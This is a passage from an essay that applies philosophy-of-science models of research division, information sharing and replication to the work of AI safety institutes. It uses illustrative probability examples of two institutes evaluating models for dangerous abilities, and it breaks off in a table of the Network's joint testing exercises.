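Kitcher had expected this objection. He replied that exact probabilities are an idealisation, like the ones philosophers already use when they write about evidence. He thought that scientists' rough sense of when a method has too many people working on it, or too few to make progress, could stand in for the numbers. His reply defends the success functions better than it defends the simulations, because a scientist who can't see what others are doing can't tell that a method is overcrowded.

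Even if the priority rule tempts some scientists to take risks, the way new labs form may work against risky research. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor 2019) models a community in which successful labs train students who go on to found similar labs. Safe projects succeed reliably, and students can carry them on. Risky projects occasionally bring a lot of credit, which by itself helps risky labs spread. But students often can't repeat a supervisor's risky success, and in that case safe labs gradually take over.

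Supporters of split research point to past breakthroughs. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) say the Covid-19 vaccines, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the structure of DNA all came from rival lines of work, none of them obviously right at the start. They argue that groups of AI agents will need the same variety to make discoveries. The examples are all successes, so they can't show how often a field split its efforts and gained nothing. But if institutes come to rely on AI agents for research, one that runs many copies of the same model may find that they all favour the same approach.

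### From scientists to institutes

AI safety institutes don't work under the priority rule. They answer to ministers, who are unlikely to reward an institute for trying an unfashionable method that fails. The nearest comparison may be structural genomics groups, large projects that work out the shapes of as many proteins as possible. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that these groups care less about winning races than university labs do, and never publish most of the structures they solve. If institutes are similar, they may avoid the worst effects of racing, but they also lack the incentive that moves teams from A to B in the models, so someone would have to arrange the split deliberately.

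Institutes are better placed to do that than 500 individual scientists who can see only their neighbours. The Network has ten members whose staff meet regularly, so each could tell the others what it is working on. Kitcher also noticed that when a method needs a critical mass, one person who switches to it achieves nothing, and a large community can get stuck on one method. His remedy was a lab director who can move a whole group at once, which the head of an institute can also do.

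The panel of a joint grant competition can also choose the mix of approaches. But if it funds proposals strictly in order of merit, it will repeat the mistake of Kitcher's chemists. The top ten proposals may all use approach A, and the tenth may add less than the best proposal for approach B. The panel would need to judge each proposal by what it adds to those already chosen.

Nobody knows the success functions for AI safety research, or even whether a given way of detecting hidden abilities has a 60 percent or a 6 percent chance of working. But the exact numbers matter less than they seem to. In the ten-team example, every split from nine teams on A and one on B to four on A and six on B beats putting everyone on A. Splitting also protects against ranking the approaches wrongly. If B were the better approach, with the two ceilings swapped, ten teams on A would succeed only 29 percent of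 the time, compared with 55 percent for seven on A and three on B.

The number of capable teams is a more serious limit. Most institutes are small and have to spread their staff across many subjects. If only three or four teams worldwide are strong on a question, the example suggests they should all work on the best approach unless the alternatives are nearly as good. The models therefore support splitting most clearly in large subjects such as alignment, where grants can bring in university teams, and least clearly in narrow subjects that need rare experts.

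Time matters too, because an institute with a few weeks to test a model before its release can't try one method, wait for the result and then try another. If it wants to use more than one approach, it has to run them at the same time or find a partner to run the others. For longer research, Scherer's two rounds would be sensible, with several small projects first and then a second set chosen based on the results.

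### What the models leave out

These arguments favour trying different approaches to the same problem, but they give no reason for a second team to repeat the first team's work. In Kitcher's model, a new team on approach A raises the chance that A produces an answer, but it doesn't check an answer that A has already produced. No one needs to check it, because Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise whether an answer is correct. Strevens's case for the priority rule is strongest where a second success adds little. Dasgupta and Maskin treat a second discovery as worthless to society, but add in a footnote that independent confirmation is "a different matter altogether".

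Kitcher assumes that a reported success or failure is never false. This is reasonable for a fighter plane, which either flies well or doesn't, and for some safety research, such as a search for a detection method that others can try out for themselves. It suits evaluations badly, because a finding that a model is no help to hackers may only reflect poor prompts. Kitcher's formula leaves out the value of a second institute catching that mistake. Including it would require allowing for the chance that a reported result is false.

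## Do researchers who share everything search too narrowly?

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is before they start. Real researchers learn this by trying methods and seeing their colleagues' results. Sharing results saves time, but if everyone sees the same discouraging early results, they may all drop a good idea too soon. Philosophers have studied this problem with two kinds of computer simulation. In one, scientists search a map of possible approaches and can see where others have been. In the other, they choose between two options and see some of their colleagues' data.

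### Followers and mavericks

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models a research topic as a landscape. Each square on a 101 by 101 grid stands for one approach, meaning a particular question studied with particular instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. Neighbouring squares stand for similar approaches. The height of a square is the importance of what a scientist would discover there. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. The simulated scientists start at random points on the flat ground and don't know where the hills are.

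Some of the scientists, called controls, ignore everyone else. They keep going while the ground rises and turn in a random direction when it falls. Followers look at the eight squares around them and prefer the ones that others have visited and found to be higher. Mavericks also check where others have been, but prefer squares that nobody has visited.

The mavericks did far better than the followers. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, taking 80 steps on average. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers did so only 12 percent of the time. Groups of 400 mavericks visited 90 percent of the squares on the hills within 200 steps, while groups of 400 followers leveled off at 17 percent.

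When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to 400 followers, the group visited 28 percent of the hills. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks had led stuck followers to better ground, and they recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks. They preferred this mix to mavericks alone because new approaches probably cost more than familiar ones, although their simulation did not include costs. But ten mavericks with no followers visited 12 percent of the hills, about as much as the ten had added to the group's total.

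### Mistakes in the code

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the original program and found that two of the three rules did not work as published. The controls stood still 98 percent of the time on flat ground. The published rule let followers move to a visited square only if it was higher than their own, but the program also let them move to one of equal height. A follower alone on flat ground would therefore step back and forth between the same two squares forever.

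| Rule | Ten scientists find both peaks, original code | Ten scientists find both peaks, corrected code | Median steps for 100 scientists to find both, corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% | 41 |
| Followers | 0% | 79% | 52 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% | 54 |

With the code corrected, followers found the peaks about as often and as quickly as mavericks, and the controls did better than both by ignoring everyone else. The two teams used different rules for ending a run, which may explain part of the drop in the mavericks' performance. In groups of 100, mavericks still explored 37 percent of the hills, compared with 23 percent for followers.

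Alexander and colleagues also measured the progress of followers and mavericks separately in mixed groups. A hundred followers explored 23 percent of the hills by themselves and 21 percent with 50 mavericks among them. The mavericks did not help the followers, so the mixed group's extra progress came from the mavericks alone.

They then tried groups in which everyone follows the same rule, loosely based on how birds flock. Each scientist turns away from anyone who comes too close and occasionally guesses the right direction to the nearest peak. A hundred such scientists found both peaks in a median of 37 steps, helped by both the correct guesses and keeping apart. A group can therefore spread out well even if all its members choose topics the same way, as long as they know where the others are working.

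Avoiding questions others have studied makes sense only if their answers were right. In these simulations, every visit to a square reveals its true value. Alexander and colleagues point out that if scientists sometimes misjudged a square, mavericks could miss a peak for a very long time, because they avoid squares others have visited. An institute that avoids every question another institute has already answered takes the same risk.

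The results also depend on the shape of the landscape. Alexander and colleagues found that copying other people's improvements sped scientists up on smoother landscapes, but made no difference to how well they did on one so rugged that a small change can turn a good approach into a bad one. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended the original model and found that learning from others and mixing ways of working helped only on sufficiently difficult problems. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* reproduced the 2009 results in a different programming language but found that small changes to the scientists' rules could change those results a good deal.

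### How far researchers can see

In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) raised other objections to the original rules. Followers spend much of their time repeating work whose results they could read, which is pointless in a simulation where nobody makes mistakes. All the scientists can also see and move only one square at a time, which would mean they know nothing about work they could learn to do within a few months.

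Thoma replaced the followers with extractors, who work as close as they can to the best thing anyone else has found without repeating it, and the mavericks with explorers, who move as far as they can from what others have done. Thoma then varied how many squares away the scientists could see and move.

When group members could see only one square away, groups made up only of explorers did best. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15 percent of the value in the landscape, while a group split evenly between explorers and extractors had found 8 percent. When members could see three or more squares away, mixed groups did best because extractors could see what the explorers had found and reach it. Mixed groups were also more consistent. With a range of ten squares, results varied about four times as much for groups made up only of extractors as for groups with 40 percent explorers.

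When everyone could see and reach the whole landscape, mixed groups still did best, but progress slowed again. Once someone found the higher hill, the extractors all went there and neglected the lower one.

Explorers helped the group but gained little themselves. With a range of ten squares, the average extractor found more than four times as much as the average explorer. Thoma suggests that scientists still explore because grants and fame go disproportionately to novel work, though these rewards matter less to a public institute.

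### Two treatments and a network of doctors

A scientist in these landscapes learns immediately how good an approach is. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) adapted a model by two economists to study the case in which results depend partly on luck.

In one version, doctors choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that they know is either very slightly better or very slightly worse. The new treatment is in fact better, and works 50.1 percent of the time. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in it and gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment looks better. The doctors then revise their confidence with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and choose again.

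Only the doctors who use the new treatment produce evidence about it. If they all lose faith in it and go back to the old one, nobody collects more data, and the group keeps using the worse treatment permanently.

Zollman compared several networks of doctors, including a ring, where each doctor sees the results of two neighbours, and a complete network, where everyone sees everything. The complete network settled on a treatment fastest but chose the wrong one most often. The ring was slower and more reliable.

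Suppose ten doctors are all 60 percent confident in the new treatment, so they all try it. In a complete network, everyone sees results from the same 10,000 patients. If the treatment happens to work for 4,949 of them or fewer, everyone's confidence falls below 50 percent and all ten doctors abandon it. The chance of this is about 11 percent in the first round alone. In a ring, each doctor sees results from only 3,000 patients, and any particular doctor has about a 2.5 percent chance of giving up. The others keep using the treatment, and their later results may persuade those who gave up to try it again.

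### The bacterium in the stomach

The history of peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut) looks like a real case of this. From the late nineteenth century, some doctors thought bacteria caused ulcers and others blamed acid. In 1954, a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria, and concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination. Most researchers then gave up on the bacterial explanation.

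In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacterium now known as *Helicobacter pylori* in a human stomach. He and Barry Marshall had great trouble convincing their colleagues that it caused ulcers. Marshall eventually drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill, and cured himself with antibiotics. The two won the Nobel Prize in 2005, and doctors now treat ulcers caused by the bacterium with antibiotics.

Part of this story fits Zollman's model well. One widely read study led nearly everyone to drop an idea that was right, and for more than 20 years hardly anyone produced the evidence that could have corrected the mistake.

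The rest of the case fits the model less well. Misleading results in the model come from bad luck, which testing more patients would correct. Palmer already had plenty of patients, but he missed the bacteria because he used a stain that doesn't show them clearly. Another thousand patients with the same stain would probably have given the same answer. There was too little communication as well as too much. From 1958 a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics, by all accounts very successfully, but he couldn't publish his results or convince the authorities, who eventually fined him. The case is also famous because the majority was wrong. If acid had been the cause, few people would remember the researchers who sensibly dropped the bacterial explanation. The case is therefore better evidence for having teams use different methods than for having them see less of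 each other's work.

### A narrow range of hard problems

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with many other parameter values. The ring clearly beat the complete network only when the two treatments were nearly equal, the group was small, and each doctor collected little data per round. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 percent. The advantage was larger with fewer patients per round.

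In large groups, the ring was slightly more accurate than the complete network but much slower. With 100 doctors and a treatment that worked 50.1 percent of the time, the ring was right in every run and the complete network in 99.1 percent, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20. Choosing the worse treatment is also a small mistake here, because it works for only one fewer patient in a thousand.

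Rosenstock and colleagues also disliked the remedy of having researchers look at fewer of each other's results, since researchers need those results most when good data are scarce. They thought it better for some researchers to keep working on the option that looks worse, or for the whole field to demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. They cite simulations in which doctors sometimes try the treatment they think is inferior. If the doctors do this often enough, the complete network does better than the ring. Well-connected groups also do better than sparsely connected ones when some members try to promote their own view whatever the evidence, which matters for institutes that get some of their information from companies with a stake in the answer.

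Experiments with people give Zollman's result some support. Rosenstock and colleagues mention one in which volunteers searched for high payoffs, and the less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches.

What researchers exchange also matters. In *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018), simulated scientists exchange arguments as well as support for their theories. Each theory is a tree of hypotheses that rival theories can attack, and a scientist who learns of an attack looks for a defence before giving up. Although reading other people's work takes time away from research, groups that shared nothing with other groups generally did worst, and more sharing made scientists faster or at least did no harm. The test of success was easier than Zollman's, since the best theory only had to have at least as many scientists as any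 rival.

Zollman has since qualified his own view, concluding in an overview of this research that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe (Zollman 2025).

### Keeping an unpopular option alive

In all the network models, a group needs to try both options for long enough to compare them, and then choose one. In a 2010 version of the ulcer model, stubborn doctors, who needed a lot of evidence to change their minds, kept both treatments in use even with no limits on communication. When the doctors were very stubborn, the complete network did best. But doctors who were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

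Other simulations suggest that a group can also do better if its members pick at random among the solutions that are better than their own, instead of always copying the best one. A funder can get a similar effect, without anyone hiding results, by paying one team to continue with the less popular option.

*Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) simulates a community that also includes people who repeat experiments. Some scientists make small changes to the accepted theory, some add complications to it, some ignore it and propose something at random, and some rerun the previous experiment with new data. Communities dominated by one type did well on some goals and badly on others. An even mix did best across all the goals, which included how soon scientists found the truth, whether they stuck with it and how often results held up on repetition.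 Devezer and colleagues also found that repeatable results need not be true. The repeaters use the same method as the first team, as if a second doctor had repeated Palmer's study with the same stain.

### What institutes could share, and when

Nobody has fitted any of these models to AI safety institutes, and Weisberg and Muldoon say that their landscape does not represent any particular field. The simulations also assume that every researcher can take up any approach equally well. Institutes have different budgets, skills, legal powers and access to secrets, so a small one can't simply move to a subject that a large one has neglected. The assumption would be closer to the truth if all institutes used the same AI agents for research. The simulated landscape also stays fixed, while companies keep replacing their models, so a finding about one model may not hold for the next. Institutes can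 use the simulations to learn about certain mistakes, but not to decide how many teams to put on a question or how long to keep those teams apart.

Institutes gain most and risk least by sharing their plans. Mavericks, explorers and flocking scientists can avoid one another only because they know where the others have been or are going. If the institutes specialize, they must also share their findings, because groups that split a question between them can't answer it without pooling their results (Angere and Olsson 2016).

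Whether to share interim results depends on how easily luck could mislead people. If a new model solves 60 percent of a large set of hacking tasks and the previous model solved 20 percent, the difference is too large to be chance, and an institute that held the result back could use up much of the time left before the new model's release.

Zollman's worry applies better to human uplift studies. Few institutes can run them, each study may have few participants, and the effect they measure may be small. If the first study finds no benefit and everyone hears about it, the other institutes may cancel theirs and never learn whether the result was a fluke. They could prevent this by agreeing in advance how many participants they need in total before drawing a conclusion, and by finishing every study they start. They could then share all their data as it came in.

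The same goes for research on safety methods. If early results for an unpopular method are poor, one institute could agree to keep working on it for a fixed period, say two years, and then review it with the others.

Agreeing on methods early saves effort and makes results comparable, but it also means every team starts searching from the same place. If every laboratory in the 1950s had agreed to use Palmer's stain, their results would have matched and they would all have missed the bacteria. Early agreement is reasonable for automated tests, on which the Network already has a joint guide. Methods for testing AI agents are less settled, so it would be safer for two or three institutes to develop their own first and agree only on what they will report.

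Working apart and then comparing makes most sense when one institute is checking another's answer, for a reason the models leave out. If institute B knows A's score, it may stop looking for better prompts once it matches that score. B can avoid this by fixing its method and recording its result before it sees A's. The two teams then need to stay apart for only one test, a much shorter delay than the ring of doctors had to accept.

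## What is a second, independent study worth?

A second study is useful because the first one may be wrong. More data can reduce random error, but it can't fix a poor prompt or a flawed set of tasks. A second team might avoid those mistakes if it starts from scratch. The value of its work depends on how often such mistakes happen and on what people would do differently after finding one.

### Two tests of the same model

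Suppose one in ten new models has a dangerous ability, such as guiding a beginner through a cyberattack. Institute A's test catches the ability 80 percent of the time and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of models without it. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.

If A tests 1,000 models, 100 of them are dangerous. A catches 80 of these and misses 20. Of the 900 harmless models, A wrongly flags 90 and clears 810. Of the 830 models that A clears in total, 20, or 2.4 percent, are dangerous. A flag is less conclusive, because only 80 of the 170 flagged models, or 47 percent, are dangerous. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so even a 10 percent false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

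Institute B then tests the same 1,000 models. Its test is as good as A's, and the two make their mistakes independently, so B is no more likely to miss a dangerous model that A missed than one that A caught. Of the 20 dangerous models that A cleared, B catches 16 and misses 4. Both institutes clear 733 models, and 0.5 percent of those are dangerous. Both flag 73, and 88 percent of those are dangerous. They disagree about 194 models, of which 16 percent are dangerous.

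Bayes' rule gives the same figures with less counting. It multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous, here 1 to 9, by how many times as likely the result is from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. An alarm is eight times as likely from a dangerous model, so the odds become 8 to 9 after one alarm and 64 to 9 after two.

Under the rule, a second multiplication is valid only if B's result is new evidence. If B runs A's tasks with A's prompts and repeats all of A's mistakes, the chance of danger is still 2.4 percent after two clean results and 47 percent after two alarms. Real institutes probably fall between full overlap and full independence. The middle column below assumes that B's result copies A's for half of the models and is independent for the rest.

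| Results from A and B | Independent mistakes | B copies A half the time | B always copies A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Both alarms | 88% | 59% | 47% |
| One of each | 16% | 16% | Never happens |

An official who reads two matching reports on one model can't tell from the results alone which column applies. The official also needs to know something about how the two teams worked, and measuring how much their mistakes overlap is a separate problem.

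The starting rate matters as well. If four in ten models had the dangerous ability, one clean result from the same test would leave a 13 percent chance that the model has it, and two would leave a 3 percent chance. As companies build more capable models and the starting rate rises, a single clean result becomes less reassuring, even if the test remains equally accurate.

### Checking A's work or starting on something new

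B's second look finds 16 dangerous models that A missed. If B used the same effort to test for another danger that nobody was looking for, and that danger was equally common and serious, B would find 80. In this example, testing for a new danger is worth five times as much as checking for the same one again.

The value of a second study relative to a study of a new subject depends on how good the tests are. If a test catches a share s of dangerous models, an independent second test finds (1 − s) times as many new ones as the first did. A second study is therefore worth half as much as a study of a new subject if the test catches half of the dangerous models, and 70 percent as much if it catches 30 percent. This favors specialization when tests are good and some dangers have no one looking for them. B should then study one of those dangers, unless A's subject is far more serious than any of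 them.

The calculation leaves out false alarms. B's second look also flags 81 harmless models that A had rightly cleared, about five for every dangerous one it catches, and someone has to investigate these. The calculation also assumes that B would be as good at the new subject as at the old one, which is unlikely at first.

The larger difficulty is that A doesn't know s, because A gets the same clean result whether an ability is absent or missed. B can help find out by independently repeating a sample of A's tests. If B often finds abilities that A missed, A's test is weaker than A thought, and the other governments shouldn't rely on it alone. So institutes that want to specialize still need some redundancy to learn whether specializing is safe.

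A check is also worthless if it can't change anyone's decision, and INESIA told evaluators to start by asking whether it could. In the example, a model with one alarm and one clean result has a 16 percent chance of being dangerous. If a government would act at 16 percent, it should have B recheck A's clean results. Rechecking the alarms would be pointless, because the government would act even if B's result were clean. If it wouldn't act at 16 percent, B should recheck the alarms instead.

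### Choosing what to repeat

Psychologists have argued about the value of repeating a study more than most researchers, because other teams could not reproduce many of their findings. Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, estimate that under 30 percent of published findings in social psychology and about half in cognitive psychology replicate.

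Some psychologists replied to calls for more replication that repeating a large field study costs too much. Lakens (2018), in *The Costs and Benefits of Replications*, a blog post based on a paper with Coles and three other colleagues, objected that they never said how much was too much or what the benefit would be. High cost alone doesn't settle the matter, since physicists at CERN run two detectors on one collider, at great expense, so that separate teams can check each other. Coles and colleagues wanted researchers to use decision theory, which means writing down the probabilities, costs and benefits and comparing them. They noted that exact repeats are most useful if many published findings are false. If most are true, researchers may learn more by testing the same idea in a new setting.

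*Deciding what to replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2020) builds a model on this idea. It counts a study as a replication only if a matching result would raise confidence in the original claim and a conflicting one would lower it. By that definition, an institute that always copied another's mistakes wouldn't be doing replications.

The model gives each claim a value, V, which is how important it is to know whether the claim is true. It also gives the claim an uncertainty, U, between 0 and 1. U is 0 when people are sure either way and 1 when they think the claim is as likely to be true as false. The claim's present usefulness is V × (1 − U). A replication that removed all doubt would raise this to V, so the most anyone can gain from repeating the study is

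replication value = V × U

Real replications leave some doubt, so this estimate overstates the gain, but it can still rank candidate studies correctly. Cost is the last consideration. If three studies have the same replication value and a team can afford either the expensive one or both cheap ones, it should repeat the cheap ones.

Researchers already think roughly this way. Isager reviewed 85 published replications, 68 of which gave a reason for the choice of study. The reasons included the importance of the topic in 52 cases, the uncertainty of the evidence in 51, the researchers' own interests in 16, and cost or feasibility in only four.

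To rank hundreds of candidates quickly, Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, replaced V and U with numbers that anyone can look up:

replication value ≈ C / (Y + 1) × 1 / √n

C is the number of times other papers have cited the study, Y is its age in years and n is its number of participants. A four-year-old study with 60 citations and 36 participants scores 60/5 × 1/√36, or 2. With 144 participants it would score 1. Isager and colleagues suggest using the score to make a shortlist, then reading those studies closely before choosing.

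As a first check, Isager and colleagues used the formula to score 167 psychology studies that other teams had repeated and a comparison group of 4,071 studies that few teams had repeated. The median score was 1.01 for the repeated studies and 0.22 for the comparison group. The formula therefore roughly matches researchers' existing choices about what to repeat, but it could do so even if those choices are bad. Isager and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

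Not everyone wants to use a formula to choose which studies to replicate. Rolf Zwaan and colleagues, who had called for more replication in psychology, thought that researchers should follow their own interests and expertise, as they do in original work. In *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, Bekkers (2025) would rank studies by their effect on society and the severity of the test, instead of by citations and sample size. In *The value of replications goes beyond replicability*, Feldman (2025), whose team has completed more than 120 replications, pointed out that replicators go through the original study in great detail and find errors that no formula would predict. Feldman also reported that reviewers had already used the formula to judge his team's papers, although it was meant to help researchers pick a study.

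Multiplying importance by uncertainty carries over to AI safety institutes, but citation counts and sample size are poor measures of the two. An institute's report may influence a release long before any academic cites it. A hacking test with 2,000 tasks has a small 1/√n, but if the prompts were bad, all 2,000 answers are misleading. In a 2025 reply to their critics, Isager and colleagues agreed that users in law or medicine would need their own measure of value. An institute could use the harm that would follow if a government or company acted on a wrong answer.

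That harm also depends on the direction of the mistake. After one alarm, the model in the example is 47 percent likely to be dangerous, which is close to maximum uncertainty, while after a clean result the uncertainty is low. If V were the same for both, institutes would nearly always repeat alarms and leave clean results alone, even though overlooking a dangerous ability may be many times worse than delaying a harmless model. Isager and colleagues mention that a fuller model could give the two outcomes different values, and institutes would need that version.

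Institutes also have far fewer candidates for replication than psychologists do. With a few dozen important evaluations a year, they could discuss each one, so a checklist might suit them better than a score. *The process of replication target selection in psychology* (2023) presents a checklist developed by surveying researchers and then asking experts to reach a consensus over several rounds.

### How much to repeat

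Lewandowsky and Oberauer simulated a community of honest scientists to see whether they should repeat every experiment or only some. The scientists run 100 experiments on a 10 by 10 grid, where each square pairs a possible cause with a possible effect. About 9 percent of the squares hold a real effect. An experiment detects a real effect 80 percent of the time, and reports an effect where none exists 5 percent of the time. On average, the scientists get 11.75 positive results, of which 7.2 are real and 4.55 are false.

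In one version, scientists repeat every positive result privately and publish only those that hold up. In the other, they publish straight away, and the community repeats only the results that interest it, roughly the top tenth by citations. Scientists find the same number of real and interesting effects in both versions. Repeating every positive result before publication takes about ten extra experiments, or about 10 percent of the total effort.

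The gap grows when the scientists have a good theory. They get more positive results, so they have more to repeat, and repeating them all before publication takes up to 40 percent more experiments. If solid evidence that an effect is absent also needs repeating, the increase is 50 percent or more. The saving from waiting until after publication remained when Lewandowsky and Oberauer raised the rate of false positives to 20 percent to imitate researchers who bend the rules.

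In *Solving the replication crisis by replicating less*, Lewandowsky called the result an inevitable consequence of one assumption, that scientists find some results more interesting than others. Most papers attract little attention, so most replications would confirm or refute findings nobody was going to use. The saving disappears only if every finding matters equally.

*Robust Science with Low Replicability?* (2020), a post on the blog Replicability-Index, expresses surprise at the suggestion that a field could be robust when only a quarter of its findings hold up. This is possible in the simulation because someone always repeats the interesting findings. In psychology hardly anyone does. Feldman puts replications at about 0.2 percent of published papers. Lewandowsky and Oberauer accept that publishing practice would have to change. They propose publishing new findings provisionally, with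 an embargo of perhaps a year on press coverage and citations, and giving co-authorship to researchers who successfully replicate them.

Devezer and colleagues simulated communities of scientists and found that results that hold up on repetition need not be true. The simulated scientists chose among 14 possible explanations. At each of 11,000 steps, one scientist used new data to test a proposal against the accepted explanation, and the winner became the accepted one. In four of the five communities, a single type of scientist made up 99 percent of the members, and in the fifth, all types had equal shares.

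Across all the simulations, how often results held up had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how long the community spent on the true explanation. When nearly everyone just added complications to the accepted theory, results held up almost every time, but the community took about 1,600 steps to reach the true explanation. Communities of scientists who ignored the accepted theory got there fastest, though their results held up less often.

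Devezer and colleagues explain this with the example of a research community that only ever compares two wrong explanations. The one closer to the truth wins reliably, so the result replicates every time even though the winning explanation is wrong. In the same way, two institutes could agree that a model does better with one prompt than another when neither has tried the prompt that would bring out its full ability.

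The simulation doesn't show that repeating a study is useless, because its scientists have no memory. One new result can overturn the accepted theory however many earlier results supported it, and a repeat adds nothing to what the community knows. In the Bayes example, by contrast, each independent result adds to the last. The simulation is better evidence against judging institutes by how often their results match.

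### A release test and an exploratory study

Institutes do some work that people act on within weeks and some that may never affect a decision. The arguments above lead to different recommendations for each kind of work.

Another made-up example concerns a test of a new model shortly before release. The dangerous ability would cause £1 billion of harm, and extra safeguards costing £50 million would prevent it. After A's clean result there is a 2.4 percent chance of danger, so the expected harm is £24 million and the safeguards aren't worth the money. If B then raises an alarm, which would happen about 12 percent of the time, the chance rises to 16 percent and the expected harm to about £165 million, so the safeguards are worth buying. On average, B's test is worth £13 million, or about a fifth of AISI's annual budget, before subtracting what B spends on it. The test is worth about £7 million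 if B copies A's result half the time, and nothing if B always copies it.

If A had raised an alarm, B's test would be worth nothing in this example. The safeguards would already be justified, and they would still be justified after a clean result from B, which would leave the chance of danger at 16 percent. An institute with time for only one check should use it on a clean result rather than an alarm.

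Publishing first and then repeating the studies that attract interest doesn't suit release tests, because people are already using the model by the time the community gets interested. Lewandowsky and Oberauer themselves worry about clinical trials, where doctors and the public might act on preliminary results. They also warn that people often go on believing a published finding after other teams fail to repeat it. Release tests raise similar concerns, so the second study has to come before the decision. B also has to start from its own prompts and tasks, or it could spend the last weeks before release confirming A's mistakes.

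For exploratory work, Lewandowsky and Oberauer's advice is better. Suppose A reports that a new technique can detect when a model is hiding an ability, and no one plans to use it yet. At the error rates in their simulation, a single positive finding has a 61 percent chance of being real, and one that holds up when repeated has a 96 percent chance. If other teams would spend £2 million building on the finding, a £200,000 repeat would save them about £740,000 on average by exposing false findings. The saving would be smaller in practice, because a repeat would sometimes discourage them from pursuing a real finding. But if only one finding in ten attracts that much investment, repeating every finding as soon as it appears costs £200,000 and saves about £74,000 per finding.

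So A should publish the finding as preliminary, and another institute should repeat the study when somebody is about to rely on the result. Other institutes can only do this if they know about the finding. The American centre currently doesn't publish its research, so they can't pick out its interesting results unless it shares them privately.

The same study can move from one category to the other. If A's technique becomes part of a release test, a mistake in it affects every model that A clears, and an independent check becomes far more valuable. Institutes would do well to re-examine findings whenever they build them into a test, since by then the findings may be several years old and the original team may have moved on.

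### A body whose job is to check

Scientists may have little incentive to repeat a study even when everyone agrees that it needs repeating. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argued that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, since a scientist who repeats someone else's discovery earns little credit. Romero added that Strevens's defence of the rule assumes the findings can be replicated. If many can't, the rule encourages scientists to start new projects before anyone has checked the earlier findings.

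Some checking happens by accident when researchers try to build on a result. The Institute for Progress describes the problem in biomedicine, where students who can't recreate a well-known finding often assume the mistake is theirs and move on without telling anyone, so other labs waste time on the same finding. Explicitly assigning someone to replicate results would reveal such failures sooner.

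In *Who Should Do Replication Labor?*, Romero argues that any way of organising replication should be systematic, sustainable and outcome independent, meaning that the people doing it gain no more from one result than from another. Romero uses these conditions to judge proposals to leave replication to the original researchers, the people who use their results, students or groups of many labs. Romero's own proposal, in *The Division of Replication Labor* (2018), is a profession of scientists whose main job is to confirm or refute other people's findings, with its own system of rewards.

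Institutes look well suited to running second studies. They pay salaries, so their staff don't depend on being first as university scientists do. They also have access to models that outsiders can't test. A check by another institute carries more weight than a second attempt by the original one. Lewandowsky and Oberauer report a survey of more than 100 experts in which 87 percent thought a replication more informative if a different lab did it, and none preferred the original team.

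Much of the work would also be cheap. The Institute for Progress thinks that AI could soon automate replications of computational studies if researchers share their data and code. Few biomedical studies can be replicated this way, but automated evaluations already run on computers. An AI agent could rerun hundreds of them and look for scoring errors. It would be less useful for finding tasks that the first team should have included, especially if both institutes used the same agent.

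Institutes would still struggle to meet Romero's conditions. The first is the hardest because most institutes test models only with the developer's consent. An institute that often contradicted a developer's clean results might lose some of its access, and a government might not welcome a report that embarrassed an ally's institute. The European AI Office is better protected because it can demand access, but enforcement will take up much of its small safety team's time.

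Systematic checking would mean deciding what to repeat before the results are known. The Network's members have run some tests in common, but those were joint exercises rather than independent repeats. A standing rule might require institutes to repeat every clean result on biological weapons and a random tenth of everything else. Without the random tenth, institutes would check only the results that already looked suspicious and would never learn how often the ordinary ones were wrong.

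The third condition is funding and staff for many years. A government can cut a checking programme more easily than a headline project, because a programme that finds few mistakes looks wasteful, even if that is because the first tests were good. Good researchers may also not want the job. Feldman describes how colleagues call replicators incompetent when a replication fails and dismiss the work as unsurprising when it succeeds.

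A new international body that only checked other people's evaluations would also struggle to check them well. To notice that an evaluation used a weak prompt, its staff would need to know how to find a strong one, and they learn that by running original tests. It would be more practical for each of the larger institutes to set aside a fixed share of staff time, perhaps a tenth, for independent checks of the others, and to rotate people through the job. Smaller members could specialize in checking one kind of test. Singapore's institute, for instance, could check tests of whole AI systems, which it already knows well, without building a full testing programme of its own.

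## What happened when the institutes ran the same tests?

The Network's members have published results from three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. These exercises are the most direct evidence of what happens when institutes overlap. In the first, three institutes tested the same model separately and got different scores, in one case because of a mistake. For the next two, the members agreed on more of the method beforehand, which saved time but left fewer separate results to compare.

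| Exercise | Who ran the main tests | What other members did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, each separately | Discussed the results |
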